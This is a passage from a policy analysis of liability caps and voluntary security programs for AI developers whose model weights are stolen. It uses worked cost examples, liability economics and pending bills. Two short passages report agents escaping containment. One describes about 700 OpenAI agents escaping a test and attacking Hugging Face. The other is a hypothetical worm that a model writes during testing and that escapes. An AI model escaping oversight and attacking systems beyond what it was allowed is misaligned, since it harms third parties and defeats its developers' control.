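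If someone steals a model and uses it to cause harm, the developer could blame the thief. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts now tend to excuse a defendant for someone else's crime only if the crime was unforeseeable, and that developers have themselves warned that criminals could misuse their models. But van der Merwe and colleagues also call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept," which judges sometimes use to spare a defendant they think it would be unfair to hold liable. Kierans and colleagues would like courts to treat developers like nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate.

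Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. An attack on a power grid may leave no trace of the model that helped plan it. Even if the police find the stolen weights on the attackers' computers, the developer can argue that the attackers would have succeeded with a model that anyone can download. The victims must also show that reasonable security would have prevented the theft.

Finally, many victims could not recover their losses even if they proved all of this. Negligence law mainly protects people and their property, and it usually gives strangers nothing for purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people, including their customers, from their homes. After the attack on the grid, the patients' families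 and the owners of the burned-out equipment could seek damages, but most of the closed businesses could not, and lost business may be most of the harm in a large cyberattack.

Victims must overcome all of these obstacles to win, so a claim can be plausible at every step and still probably fail. As an invented example, victims might have a 60 percent chance of establishing a duty that covers the thief's crime. They might also have a 50 percent chance of proving each of the other three points, which are that the developer was careless, that its model made the attack possible, and that reasonable security would have prevented the theft. If the four questions are independent, the victims have a 7.5 percent chance of winning.

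### When the developer's own agents do the harm

A developer has fewer defenses when its own AI agents cause the damage. About 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to an investigation by the research group METR that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes. OpenAI could not blame someone who had stolen the model, and nobody had to trace the model to OpenAI because the company had announced that its agents were responsible.

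Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar case two years earlier, in which a computer worm that a model wrote during testing escapes and damages machines around the world. They thought a developer could plausibly be liable under existing law for failing to contain it.

OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The complaint alleges that the company broke a California law against unauthorized computer access, and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defense. The federal hacking statute would be harder to apply because prosecutors must prove that the intrusion was intentional, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. One lawyer interviewed by Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, says, however, that after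 several such incidents a company can no longer claim it did not know what its agents might do. In a negligence case, which does not require intent, that history would be strong evidence that the next attack was foreseeable.

A safe harbor's value to developers depends on whether it covers only theft or also harm caused by their own agents. If it covers only theft, developers remain exposed to the kind of lawsuit they already face. Developers will value the broader version more, but people harmed by a runaway agent would lose their rights in exchange for anti-theft security that might have done nothing to protect them.

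### When a company joins

A company that considers only its own finances will join a voluntary security program if the liability relief and any other benefits are worth more than the cost of meeting the standard.

Suppose, for illustration, that a theft of a developer's weights would cause $50 billion of harm to third parties. With basic security, the chance of a theft is 1 percent a year. Meeting the program's standard costs $40 million a year and reduces the chance to 0.4 percent. Going beyond the standard costs $90 million in total and reduces it to 0.2 percent. The program caps its members' liability at $1 billion.

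If a court would hold the developer liable 5 percent of the time, the developer's expected liability with basic security is 1 percent of 5 percent of $50 billion, or $25 million a year. If it joins the program, it pays $40 million for security and has an expected liability of 0.4 percent of 5 percent of $1 billion, or $200,000. The table adds the cost of security to the expected liability for each choice.

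| Developer's choice | Yearly cost if courts hold it liable 5% of the time | Yearly cost if courts hold it liable 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security, outside the program | $25 million | $50 million |
| Meets the standard without joining | $50 million | $60 million |
| Goes beyond the standard without joining | $95 million | $100 million |
| Joins the program | $40.2 million | $40.4 million |

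The developer joins if it puts the victims' chances above about 8.1 percent, as it would at 10 percent. At 5 percent, it keeps its basic security and stays out. At 7.5 percent, it would narrowly decide against joining. Its refusal would leave everyone else worse off, because the standard would prevent an average of $300 million of harm a year for $40 million.

Relief can also go to a developer that does not need it. If the chance of liability is above about 13.3 percent, the developer would meet the standard even without a safe harbor, because better security alone would reduce its expected liability by more than $40 million. At 20 percent, for example, basic security costs it $100 million a year, meeting the standard without joining costs $80 million, and joining costs $40.8 million. The program therefore saves the developer $39.2 million for security it would have bought anyway. The public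 might still gain from having an assessor check that security, but in this example the relief changes how well the developer guards its weights only if the chance of liability is between about 8 and 13 percent.

The table also assumes that meeting the standard does not affect the chance of losing in court, but a jury would probably be more lenient toward a developer that met a recognized standard. If compliance alone reduced the chance from 10 percent to 5 percent, the developer's cost outside the program would be $50 million, the same as with basic security. The cap would then save it $9.8 million a year instead of $19.6 million.

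### Other reasons to join

At 5 percent, the liability relief is worth $15.2 million a year less than joining costs the developer. Other benefits of membership could make up the difference. As with the SAFETY Act, some customers might insist on approval, and insurers might charge approved companies less.

A theft would also hurt the developer, since a competitor could end up with its model. If that would cost the developer $3 billion, meeting the standard saves it another $18 million a year on average. The developer would then join the program and meet the standard, but only with the liability relief. If the theft would cost it $5 billion, the saving is $30 million, and the developer would meet the standard even without the safe harbor. The relief therefore matters most to a developer whose other reasons to improve its security almost justify the cost.

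Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about caps. They cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry owes after a reactor accident, as a model of how a cap can encourage companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. This is weak evidence for a voluntary security program, because nobody can legally run a commercial reactor in the United States without a federal license. The cap helped persuade companies to enter a business whose liability they feared, but they had to accept the government's safety rules with or without the cap.

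### Bills that would make relief more valuable

Legislators can increase the value of relief by making developers easier to sue. Weil (2026) proposes three changes in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Several proposals in Congress have similar aims, but most concern harm caused by AI agents or defective products and may not help the victims of a theft.

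In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them. A developer could argue that an agent running on stolen weights belongs to the thief.

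Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Its supporters argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A cap on damages would not protect anyone from criminal punishment, so a safe harbor would have to cover criminal liability separately.

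Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act would create federal products liability for AI developers, covering design defects, failures to warn, and unreasonably dangerous defects present when a system is deployed. If thieves stole a model before its developer deployed it, anyone it harmed might have no claim for the last of these.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has written two model bills for state legislatures to copy. The stricter is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make frontier AI developers strictly liable when a model causes a catastrophe, which it defines as any of the following:

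- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within a year

The bill does not mention theft, so victims could argue that its coverage of "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model" includes harm caused by a stolen one. The developer could reply that the bill declares only the development, training and release of models to be abnormally dangerous, and could add that it never released the stolen model.

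If the victims won that argument, strict liability would apply, and they would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless or that reasonable security would have stopped the thief. Suppose they still had a 60 percent chance of showing that the law applied and a 50 percent chance of linking the attack to the model. Their chance of winning would rise from 7.5 percent to 30 percent. Basic security would then cost the developer in the example $150 million a year, compared with $100 million for meeting the standard without joining and $41.2 million for joining. The safe harbor would be much more valuable to the developer, but the public would need it much less because the developer would save money by improving its security even if nobody offered it relief.

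A bill can affect the developer's decision before it becomes law. If the developer thinks strict liability has a 10 percent chance of passing, its average chance of losing in court rises from 7.5 percent to 9.75 percent. Basic security would then cost it about $49 million a year and joining about $40.4 million, so it would join. The bill has this effect only if the developer trusts that the cap would also apply to claims under the new law.

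The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat every frontier model as a product. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider whether the developer's security was good enough to prevent theft of the model's weights. The bill also provides that meeting a voluntary standard "does not by itself defeat liability." A state that passed it would therefore need to write an exception before it could offer developers a full defense for joining a security program, unless Congress preempted the state's law.

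None of these proposals has become law, and the pending bills in Congress will lapse in early January unless they pass first. They also compete with bills that would reduce developers' liability. The Trump administration has a reason to keep developers exposed to lawsuits, since generous relief would weaken existing liability law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider that law more effective than new rules.

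### Limited assets and late payment

Victims cannot collect more than a company has. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the threat of damages therefore gives a company no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it could pay.

If the developer in the example could pay at most $5 billion, its expected liability with basic security would be $5 million a year instead of $50 million, even if a court would hold it liable 10 percent of the time. It would not spend $40 million to reduce that. Joining would make financial sense only if the developer had more than $40 billion in assets that victims could collect. For a start-up with less than $1 billion, the cap would have no effect.

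A safe harbor would attract the richest developers most strongly and do least to attract those that could not compensate their victims. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. These valuations are not cash, and a developer's share price could collapse after a catastrophe involving its model, long before a court ordered it to pay. Still, a $50 billion judgment would seriously threaten a company of that size, while a smaller developer with equally dangerous weights might simply go bankrupt.

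Delay also reduces the value of relief. Tort cases can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. If a developer discounts future payments by 8 percent a year and expects to pay eight years after a theft, relief from $50 million of expected liability is worth about $27 million to it today. At that value, the developer that was willing to join at 10 percent would not join.

A legislature could counter some of these effects by requiring developers to carry liability insurance for more than they could pay themselves. Developers would then pay for the risk every year through their premiums and would have more to gain from reducing it. However, Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may be unable or unwilling to cover catastrophic risks that nobody knows how to estimate. A cap would make the risk easier to insure by limiting what the insurer could owe.

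### The White House accord

Six companies joined a voluntary AI safety program, apparently without any legal relief. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The accord is one page long. According to Basu, it calls for each company to have four levels of checks on its models, including checks by outsiders and by its own board. Duball reports that the companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and give their oversight staff enough power to stop the models from hacking other systems. News reports on the accord mention no liability cap, legal defense or immunity for the signatories, and a president could not have barred private lawsuits without authority from Congress.

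Signing may even have increased the companies' exposure to liability, since courts can consider voluntary standards in negligence cases, as Kierans and colleagues note. If a developer promised outside audits and then skipped them, a victim's lawyer could use the broken promise as evidence.

The joining rule can explain why the companies signed anyway. The accord required little of them, because it set broad goals and left them to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

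The companies had much to gain besides legal relief. They needed to reassure the public after months of incidents, and midterm elections were approaching. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Signing may also have helped them avoid stricter rules. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations," and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

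The government had also shown that it could do far more damage to a developer than most lawsuits. In June, the administration used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Fortune's *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026) described the government's power to shut the company down as a problem for Anthropic's plans to go public. In the example, joining removes only $49.6 million of expected liability in a year, even if the chance of losing in court is 10 percent. A developer with $36.5 billion in yearly revenue would lose about twice that amount, $100 million in revenue, in one day offline.

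None of the companies has said that this threat made it sign, and their motives may have differed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long called for more caution and described the accord as only "a start." All six companies joined, including some whose models the government had not restricted, so fear of export controls is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The accord shows that companies will join a cheap program without legal relief. It is poor evidence that they would join one that cost $40 million a year, let alone one that required them to rebuild data centers to keep out foreign intelligence services. The government might pressure them into joining even these programs by threatening to restrict the models of any developer that refused. However, developers would have to pay for the security for years, and the pressure would last only as long as presidents were willing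 to apply it.

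## How liability relief changes the care a company takes

Joining a security program does not always make a developer guard its weights better. Liability relief can lead a company with poor security to improve, but it can also lead a company to do only the minimum, as Florida's governor warned. The result depends mostly on how much the developer had to fear from lawsuits before the offer.

### The model of care

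Economists usually assume that a company chooses the level of care that minimizes its own spending on care plus its expected liability. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, writes the amount to minimize as

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is the company's spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of h and y, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

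If victims always sue and the company can pay in full, the formula becomes x + p(x)h, which is also the total cost to society. The company adds security until another dollar spent on it prevents only one dollar of expected harm, which is the ideal level of care. If some victims never sue, or the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company stops sooner.

A liability cap affects how much care a company takes in the same way a shortage of assets does. A developer worth $100 billion with a $1 billion cap has no more to lose in court than a developer worth $1 billion.

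### The same cap when liability is certain

In the earlier example, a theft of model weights causes $50 billion of harm, and the developer chooses between basic security, the program's standard and something better. Now suppose that courts always hold the developer liable and that it can pay in full.

| Developer's choice | Yearly cost without a program | Yearly cost for a member with a $1 billion cap |
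|---|---|---|
| Basic security | $500 million | Does not qualify |
| Meets the standard | $240 million | $44 million |
| Goes beyond the standard | $190 million | $92 million |

The developer would exceed the standard if there were no program, but with the cap it joins and only meets the standard. Its own costs fall by $146 million a year, while the expected harm from theft rises from $100 million to $200 million. Only $50 million of the developer's savings comes from spending less on security, so each dollar cut from the security budget adds two dollars of expected harm to other people.

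When the chance of liability was 10 percent, the same cap instead raised the developer's security from basic to the standard. The next table extends the example to every chance of liability.

| Chance that a court holds the developer liable | Security without the program | Security with the program | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 8% | Basic | Basic | Stays at $500 million |
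| About 8% to 13% | Basic | Meets the standard | Falls from $500 million to $200 million |
| About 13% to 50% | Meets the standard | Meets the standard | Stays at $200 million |
| Above 50% | Goes beyond the standard | Meets the standard | Rises from $100 million to $200 million |

So a legislature needs some idea of the developer's exposure before it can tell whether a cap will help.

In these figures, the chance of liability is the same whatever care the developer takes, which fits strict liability better than negligence. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing. If courts reliably required the best of the three security levels, the developer would spend $90 million a year on it and have no liability. The program would let it spend $40 million instead, so the cap would still reduce its care. If courts required only the program's standard, the developer would meet that standard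 anyway and have no use for the cap.

### Companies that cannot pay in full

A company with too few assets to pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to take care. It may also take up an activity that it would avoid if it had to pay in full (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*).

Negligence law handles this problem better than strict liability because a company that takes due care owes nothing. Suppose the developer has $15 billion in assets and courts never make mistakes. Under strict liability, its yearly cost is $150 million with basic security, $100 million at the standard and $120 million beyond it, so it chooses the standard. Under a negligence rule that requires the highest level, going beyond the standard costs it only the $90 million it spends on security. It therefore takes the ideal level of care, even though it could pay for less than a third of the harm.

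The threat of damages gives a company with very few assets little reason to take care, whichever liability rule applies. Shavell's alternatives include direct safety rules, criminal penalties and extending liability to other companies that can control the one at fault. For example, if a small AI developer had a rich parent company, making the parent liable would give it a reason to pay for the developer's security.

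### Whether meeting a standard should excuse a company

Shavell's 1983 model also covers companies that face both a mandatory standard and lawsuits. In a numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company, and the regulator cannot tell which companies are more dangerous. Without lawsuits, the regulator's best option is to require every company to spend $86.12 on care. That is too much for companies that would cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for those that would cause more.

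Adding liability can let the regulator relax the standard. If companies have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 percent of the time, the best standard is $70. Fear of lawsuits already makes companies that would cause more than about $13,000 of harm spend more than that, so only the less harmful companies need the standard. If companies have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the best standard is $86.12, the same as without liability, and adding liability has no benefit.

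A legislature that gives up liability therefore generally needs a stricter standard than one that keeps it. This is a problem for a voluntary security program, because companies can refuse to join. If the program in the stolen-weights example required the $90 million level of security, the developer would join only if its chance of liability exceeded about 25 percent. If that chance were 10 percent, it would stay out and keep its basic security.

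In *Coordinating Sanctions in Torts*, Logue (2010) asks when complying with a standard should fully protect a company from lawsuits. In Logue's simplest example, an activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $30 precaution removes the risk. If a regulator makes every company take the precaution, lawsuits add legal costs but no safety, so compliance should be a complete defense. Courts can also misjudge what care was reasonable, which may lead companies to overspend on precautions.

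The answer changes if companies differ in ways the regulator cannot see. Suppose a $5 precaution is worthwhile for everyone and reduces the expected harm from $100 to $80. Some companies could remove the remaining risk for another $25, while for the rest it would cost more than $80. The regulator can sensibly require only the $5 precaution. The threat of a lawsuit makes the first group spend the additional $25, and a defense for everyone who spent $5 would remove that threat. But Logue accepts that if only 1 percent of companies were in the first group, finding them through lawsuits would probably cost more than it was worth.

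There are so few frontier AI developers that an assessor could study each one and tailor requirements to it, which strengthens the case for excusing those that comply from liability. The case is weaker if the assessor understands a developer's systems less well than the developer does. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists such differences in knowledge among four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. The others are whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. A theft of model weights could cause more harm than the developer could pay for, and victims might never trace that harm to the stolen model. Both are reasons to rely less on lawsuits and more on direct requirements.

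### Care that stops at the standard

The best evidence that caps on damages can make organizations less careful comes from hospitals. Many states cap the noneconomic damages that medical malpractice victims can recover. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that hospitals had higher rates of preventable adverse events after states adopted these caps.

The abstract of an earlier version, which Public Citizen reprinted, describes the design. Zabinski and Black studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. They measured safety with the Patient Safety Indicators, a set of adverse-event measures developed by a federal health agency. They compared the change in those states with the change in control states over the same period, which removes the effect of any trend that all the states shared. Injuries rose after the caps but deaths did not, according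 to Relias Media, a trade publisher.

Other researchers have found smaller effects, or the opposite. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* used hospital discharge surveys from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008, and concluded that malpractice liability improves care modestly at most. Rubin and Shepherd studied accidental deaths that did not involve motor vehicles, and estimated that state limits on tort liability between 1981 and 2000 were associated with 24,000 fewer deaths in total. Caps on noneconomic damages were among the reforms associated with fewer deaths, while changes to the rule on victims' payments from other sources, a rule the SAFETY Act also overrides, were associated with more.

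Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability makes medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them. If a thief attacked a stranger with a stolen AI model, this effect would help the victim only if the developer's savings also made defensive AI tools cheaper. A review in the legal journal Jotwell of Zabinski and Black's work called the wider evidence on whether tort law deters carelessness "maddeningly inconclusive."

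The hospital results suggest that a cap on damages can reduce caution where lawsuits are a real threat, as they are in medicine. A cap would have less effect on a developer that doubts it would ever lose a case over stolen weights, because fear of lawsuits motivates less of its caution. The malpractice caps also came without conditions, so the results don't show what happens when a company has to meet a standard to get a cap. If AI developers did face strong liability, a cap on all damages could affect them more than the malpractice caps affected hospitals, which still owed patients their full medical costs and lost wages.

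A program could keep companies improving by making members pay a fixed percentage of all damages, instead of capping their liability at $1 billion. When liability is certain, the developer goes beyond the standard only if its share is more than half. But if the chance of liability is 10 percent, a share that large makes joining cost more than the $50 million the developer would pay outside the program. A share large enough to keep a developer improving when liability is certain can therefore be too large to attract one that is unlikely to be held liable.

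Two caps would work better in this example. The program could offer a $20 billion cap to developers that meet the standard and a $1 billion cap to those that go beyond it. At a 10 percent chance of liability, the developer would join and meet the standard for $48 million a year. With liability certain, it would go beyond the standard for $92 million a year, rather than just meet it for $120 million. But victims could collect the least if thieves got past the best security.

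An exclusion for gross negligence solves the narrower problem of a member that meets the standard on paper but ignores an obvious weakness. Suppose a member that would certainly be liable for a theft discovers a flaw that raises the yearly chance of theft from 0.4 percent to 1 percent, and that fixing it costs $10 million. With the $1 billion cap, the repair reduces the member's expected liability by only $6 million, so it leaves the flaw alone. If knowingly leaving the flaw meant losing the cap, its expected liability would be $500 million, and it would fix the flaw.

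The gross negligence exclusion would rarely push a developer beyond the standard, because a court is unlikely to call compliance with a recognized standard an extreme departure from ordinary care. It also makes the relief less certain. If courts wrongly found gross negligence in a tenth of the cases that a compliant developer lost, then at a 10 percent chance of liability, joining would cost about $42.4 million a year instead of $40.4 million. The developer would still join, but it might not if the program offered a smaller net benefit.

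### More of the risky activity

A developer can also increase the danger by training more models or storing their weights in more places, even if it protects each copy just as well. Suppose a second model would earn the developer $150 million a year before the costs of security and liability, and that it poses the same risks as the first. If liability were certain and uncapped, security and liability would cost at least $190 million, so the developer would not build the model. With the cap they would cost $44 million, so it would. Society would then lose $90 million a year, counting the $200 million of expected harm. But if the model also brought the public more than $90 million of benefits that the developer could not charge for, building it would be worthwhile, and the cap would have worked as the deterrence argument predicts.

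A cap is thus a subsidy for the activity it covers. Economists have tried to measure the subsidy that the nuclear industry gets from the Price-Anderson Act. Anthony Heyes, who worked on one of the estimates, described the scheme in a 2002 article for the Cato Institute. At the time, each reactor operator had to carry $200 million of insurance. If an accident cost more, all operators would share the excess equally, up to about $88 million per reactor. That made about $9.5 billion available, while credible estimates of the damage from a serious accident reached hundreds of billions.

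The Congressional Budget Office defines the subsidy as the difference between what operators would pay to insure the whole risk and what they pay for insurance up to the liability limit. Nobody sells the full coverage, so researchers must estimate its price. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, started with the premiums for the first $160 million of coverage and the nuclear regulator's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then fitted a curve to cover the losses in between. They estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the limit was $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

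Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That correction reduces the later figure to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million. But in the Cato Institute article, Heyes called both estimates "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed." The method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a disaster and set their premiums accordingly, but Heyes thought nobody knew those odds. Insurers have even less experience with stolen AI models, so an estimate of what a liability cap is worth to a developer would be at least as unreliable.

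A subsidy estimate also does not show whether the cap made reactors less safe. Heyes expected some loss of care but found little or no hard evidence of it. An economist who testified in a Canadian court case about a similar cap was sure that it raised the risk of an accident but could not say by how much. Even with a cap, an operator could lose its reactor and its reputation in an accident, and government inspectors limit its opportunities to skimp on safety. The Department of Energy (2023) maintains that its promise to cover contractors' nuclear liability supports safe practices. The department runs that arrangement and has other ways to control its contractors, so this is weak evidence about caps in general. In a voluntary program for AI developers, the assessor would have to do much of what inspectors do at a reactor.

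The usual remedy for excessive activity is to require insurance against all the harm a company might cause, since the company will drop an activity that is not worth the premium. According to Shavell, whether the company also takes more care depends on whether the insurer can observe its precautions and charge less for better ones. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $200 million that must buy $1 billion of coverage for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them less than it would if its own $200 million were at risk.

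Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that when insurers cannot see what precautions companies take, requiring a minimum level of assets may be better than requiring liability insurance. Either requirement can shut out small companies whose work is worth the risk. A security program makes an insurance requirement more attractive, because the insurer can learn about a company's precautions from the assessor's reports.

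However, the required coverage has to be large. If developers had to insure only up to the $1 billion cap, as SAFETY Act sellers do with theirs, a fair premium for a developer that meets the standard would be about $4 million a year, assuming liability is certain. That is far less than the expected harm of $200 million, so the premium would hardly discourage a developer from building the second model.

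### Victims who go unpaid

If liability is capped at $1 billion and the loss is $50 billion, victims receive 2 cents for every dollar they lost. If the developer has little money, they could still be better off than without the program. A start-up with $200 million and no insurance could pay less than half a cent per dollar, so requiring it to insure up to the cap would give victims five times as much.

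Price-Anderson also makes compensation easier to get. It created what Heyes calls a no-fault insurance regime, so victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), supporters argue that the Act provides an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not do, or might not do as quickly. Critics reply that the nuclear industry escapes the full cost of a major accident.

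The supporters' argument could apply to stolen weights, because the victims of a theft would have to prove so much. If they had a 7.5 percent chance of winning a developer's entire $10 billion, they would recover $750 million on average. A guaranteed $1 billion would be better for them, and they would get it sooner, but it would raise the developer's average payment after a theft by $250 million. The program would then have no liability relief to offer in return for security, unless the developer valued a predictable bill enough to pay more for it.

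A shared fund could pay victims more than one company's insurance would. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) criticizes the nuclear industry's version because it gives an operator no financial reason to consider the particular dangers of its plant or location. If six AI developers split the cost of a theft of model weights equally, the developer whose weights were stolen would pay a sixth. The other five would have a reason to demand better security, but only if they could inspect that developer's security and penalize failures. Charging a careless developer a larger share would preserve more of its incentive to prevent theft.

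### A standard that ages

A developer, like a certified carrier under the telecommunications bill, could keep its legal protection after new threats had made the standard too weak. Suppose new hacking methods double the chance of theft from a developer that meets the standard, from 0.4 percent to 0.8 percent, and that spending another $15 million a year on security would bring it back down. A developer that was certain to be held liable, with no cap, would reduce its expected liability by $200 million, so it would pay for the extra security. A program member with the $1 billion cap would save only $4 million, so it would not add the security until the program required it.

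Government agencies may not act in time either. Logue writes that many are bad at responding aggressively when they learn that something they approved is more dangerous than they thought. An agency would have to respond that way to revoke a company's protection before its term ends, but not to let it expire, because the protection ends unless the company shows that it meets the current standard. Revocation is still useful when a member stops complying or has lied in its application. Honest members could keep the protection they had already earned, as SAFETY Act sellers do.

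The nuclear industry shows how hard it can be to keep terms short. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended renewing the Price-Anderson Act for 10 years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were beginning to deploy new reactor designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress later extended it for 40 years, to 2065. Supporters said the liability limit gave insurers and investors certainty, according to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog that opposes the subsidy.

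A legislature can offer much of that certainty without freezing the standard by making the law last for decades and each company's approval last only a year or two. Developers could then plan on the relief being available, but would have to keep up with new threats to get it. Each update to the standard would also make membership more expensive. At a 10 percent chance of liability, joining saves the developer in the example only $9.6 million a year. If an update cost it more than that, the developer would leave the program unless the new threat had also raised its expected liability outside the program.

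## Bills that offer AI developers protection from lawsuits

Legislators in Congress, California and Illinois have proposed safe harbors for AI developers. None of the bills sets a specific security standard for model weights, and none appears to have become law with its legal protection intact.

| Bill | What the developer must do | Who checks | Claims blocked | What loses the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
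| RISE Act (Congress, 2025) | Publish technical documents about its AI product and tell professionals its limits | Nobody in advance | Claims over errors when a licensed professional uses the product for a client | Recklessness, willful misconduct, or a late update that causes harm |
| SB 813 as introduced (California, 2025) | Obtain a certificate for its model | A private body that the attorney general has approved | Claims for personal injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct, or having no certificate when the injury happens |
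| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Publish a safety and security protocol and a report on the model, and follow the protocol until release | Nobody in advance | Claims over certain catastrophes | Intentional or reckless conduct, or breaking the protocol before release |

### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. The bill would give AI developers immunity from civil liability when doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals use their products to serve clients and a product's error harms a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a "model card" describing the product's training data, testing, intended uses and limitations, and a "model specification" containing the instructions that shape its behavior. The developer would have to publish both documents before deployment,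 keep them up to date, and warn professionals about known limitations and ways the product can fail.

Suppose a doctor relies on an AI product that overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, and the patient dies. The family could sue the doctor but not the developer, even if the developer had been careless. If the developer had discovered that its product missed such interactions, it would have 30 days from the discovery to update its documents, and it would lose its immunity if it missed that deadline and the delay caused the death. If the patient died on day 20, the family would have no claim against the developer unless the developer had acted recklessly or worse.

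The bill relies partly on the deterrence argument. According to its findings, unclear liability is slowing the use of AI in professional services. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator also promises "predictable standards" and denies that the bill gives AI "blanket immunity." The documents developers publish, such as model cards, could help a doctor decide when not to trust a product. But nobody would check them before something went wrong, and a model card only has to be as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so a developer can publish little if the whole industry does.

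The RISE Act would do nothing for the security of model weights, because it does not require developers to protect them against theft. Developers would also get no immunity after a theft, since a thief is not a licensed professional serving a client. The bill allows redactions from the model specification only for trade secrets unrelated to safety, so a developer could not withhold a detail just because it would help an attacker.

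By April 2026, the bill had no cosponsors and had not advanced since its introduction, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a page in a science policy tracker. It will lapse in early January 2027, along with any other bills still pending in Congress.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbor

California's SB 813, introduced by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered AI developers legal protections in exchange for meeting voluntary standards. His office said that developers who met the standards and obtained a certificate would be eligible for the protections.

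Private bodies would write the standards and issue the certificates. The attorney general would approve each body for three years, after judging its independence and its plan for assessing models. The plan would have to cover cybersecurity and the "exfiltration" of models, which presumably includes theft of their weights. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defense to any claim except intentional misconduct.

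This bill came closer to requiring real security than the other two, because a developer would have had to satisfy an outside body. However, each private body would have decided how much security to demand, and the attorney general could not have modified its plan. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), warned that the bodies could compete for developers' business by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, the organization Fathom, hoped to become one of these bodies.

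The committee also noticed that the defense was not limited to developers. In its example, a company buys a certified self-driving system, sees that it has serious safety problems, and puts it on public roads anyway. The system kills a pedestrian, and the pedestrian's family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The attorney general could stop the private body from issuing more certificates, but that would not compensate the family.

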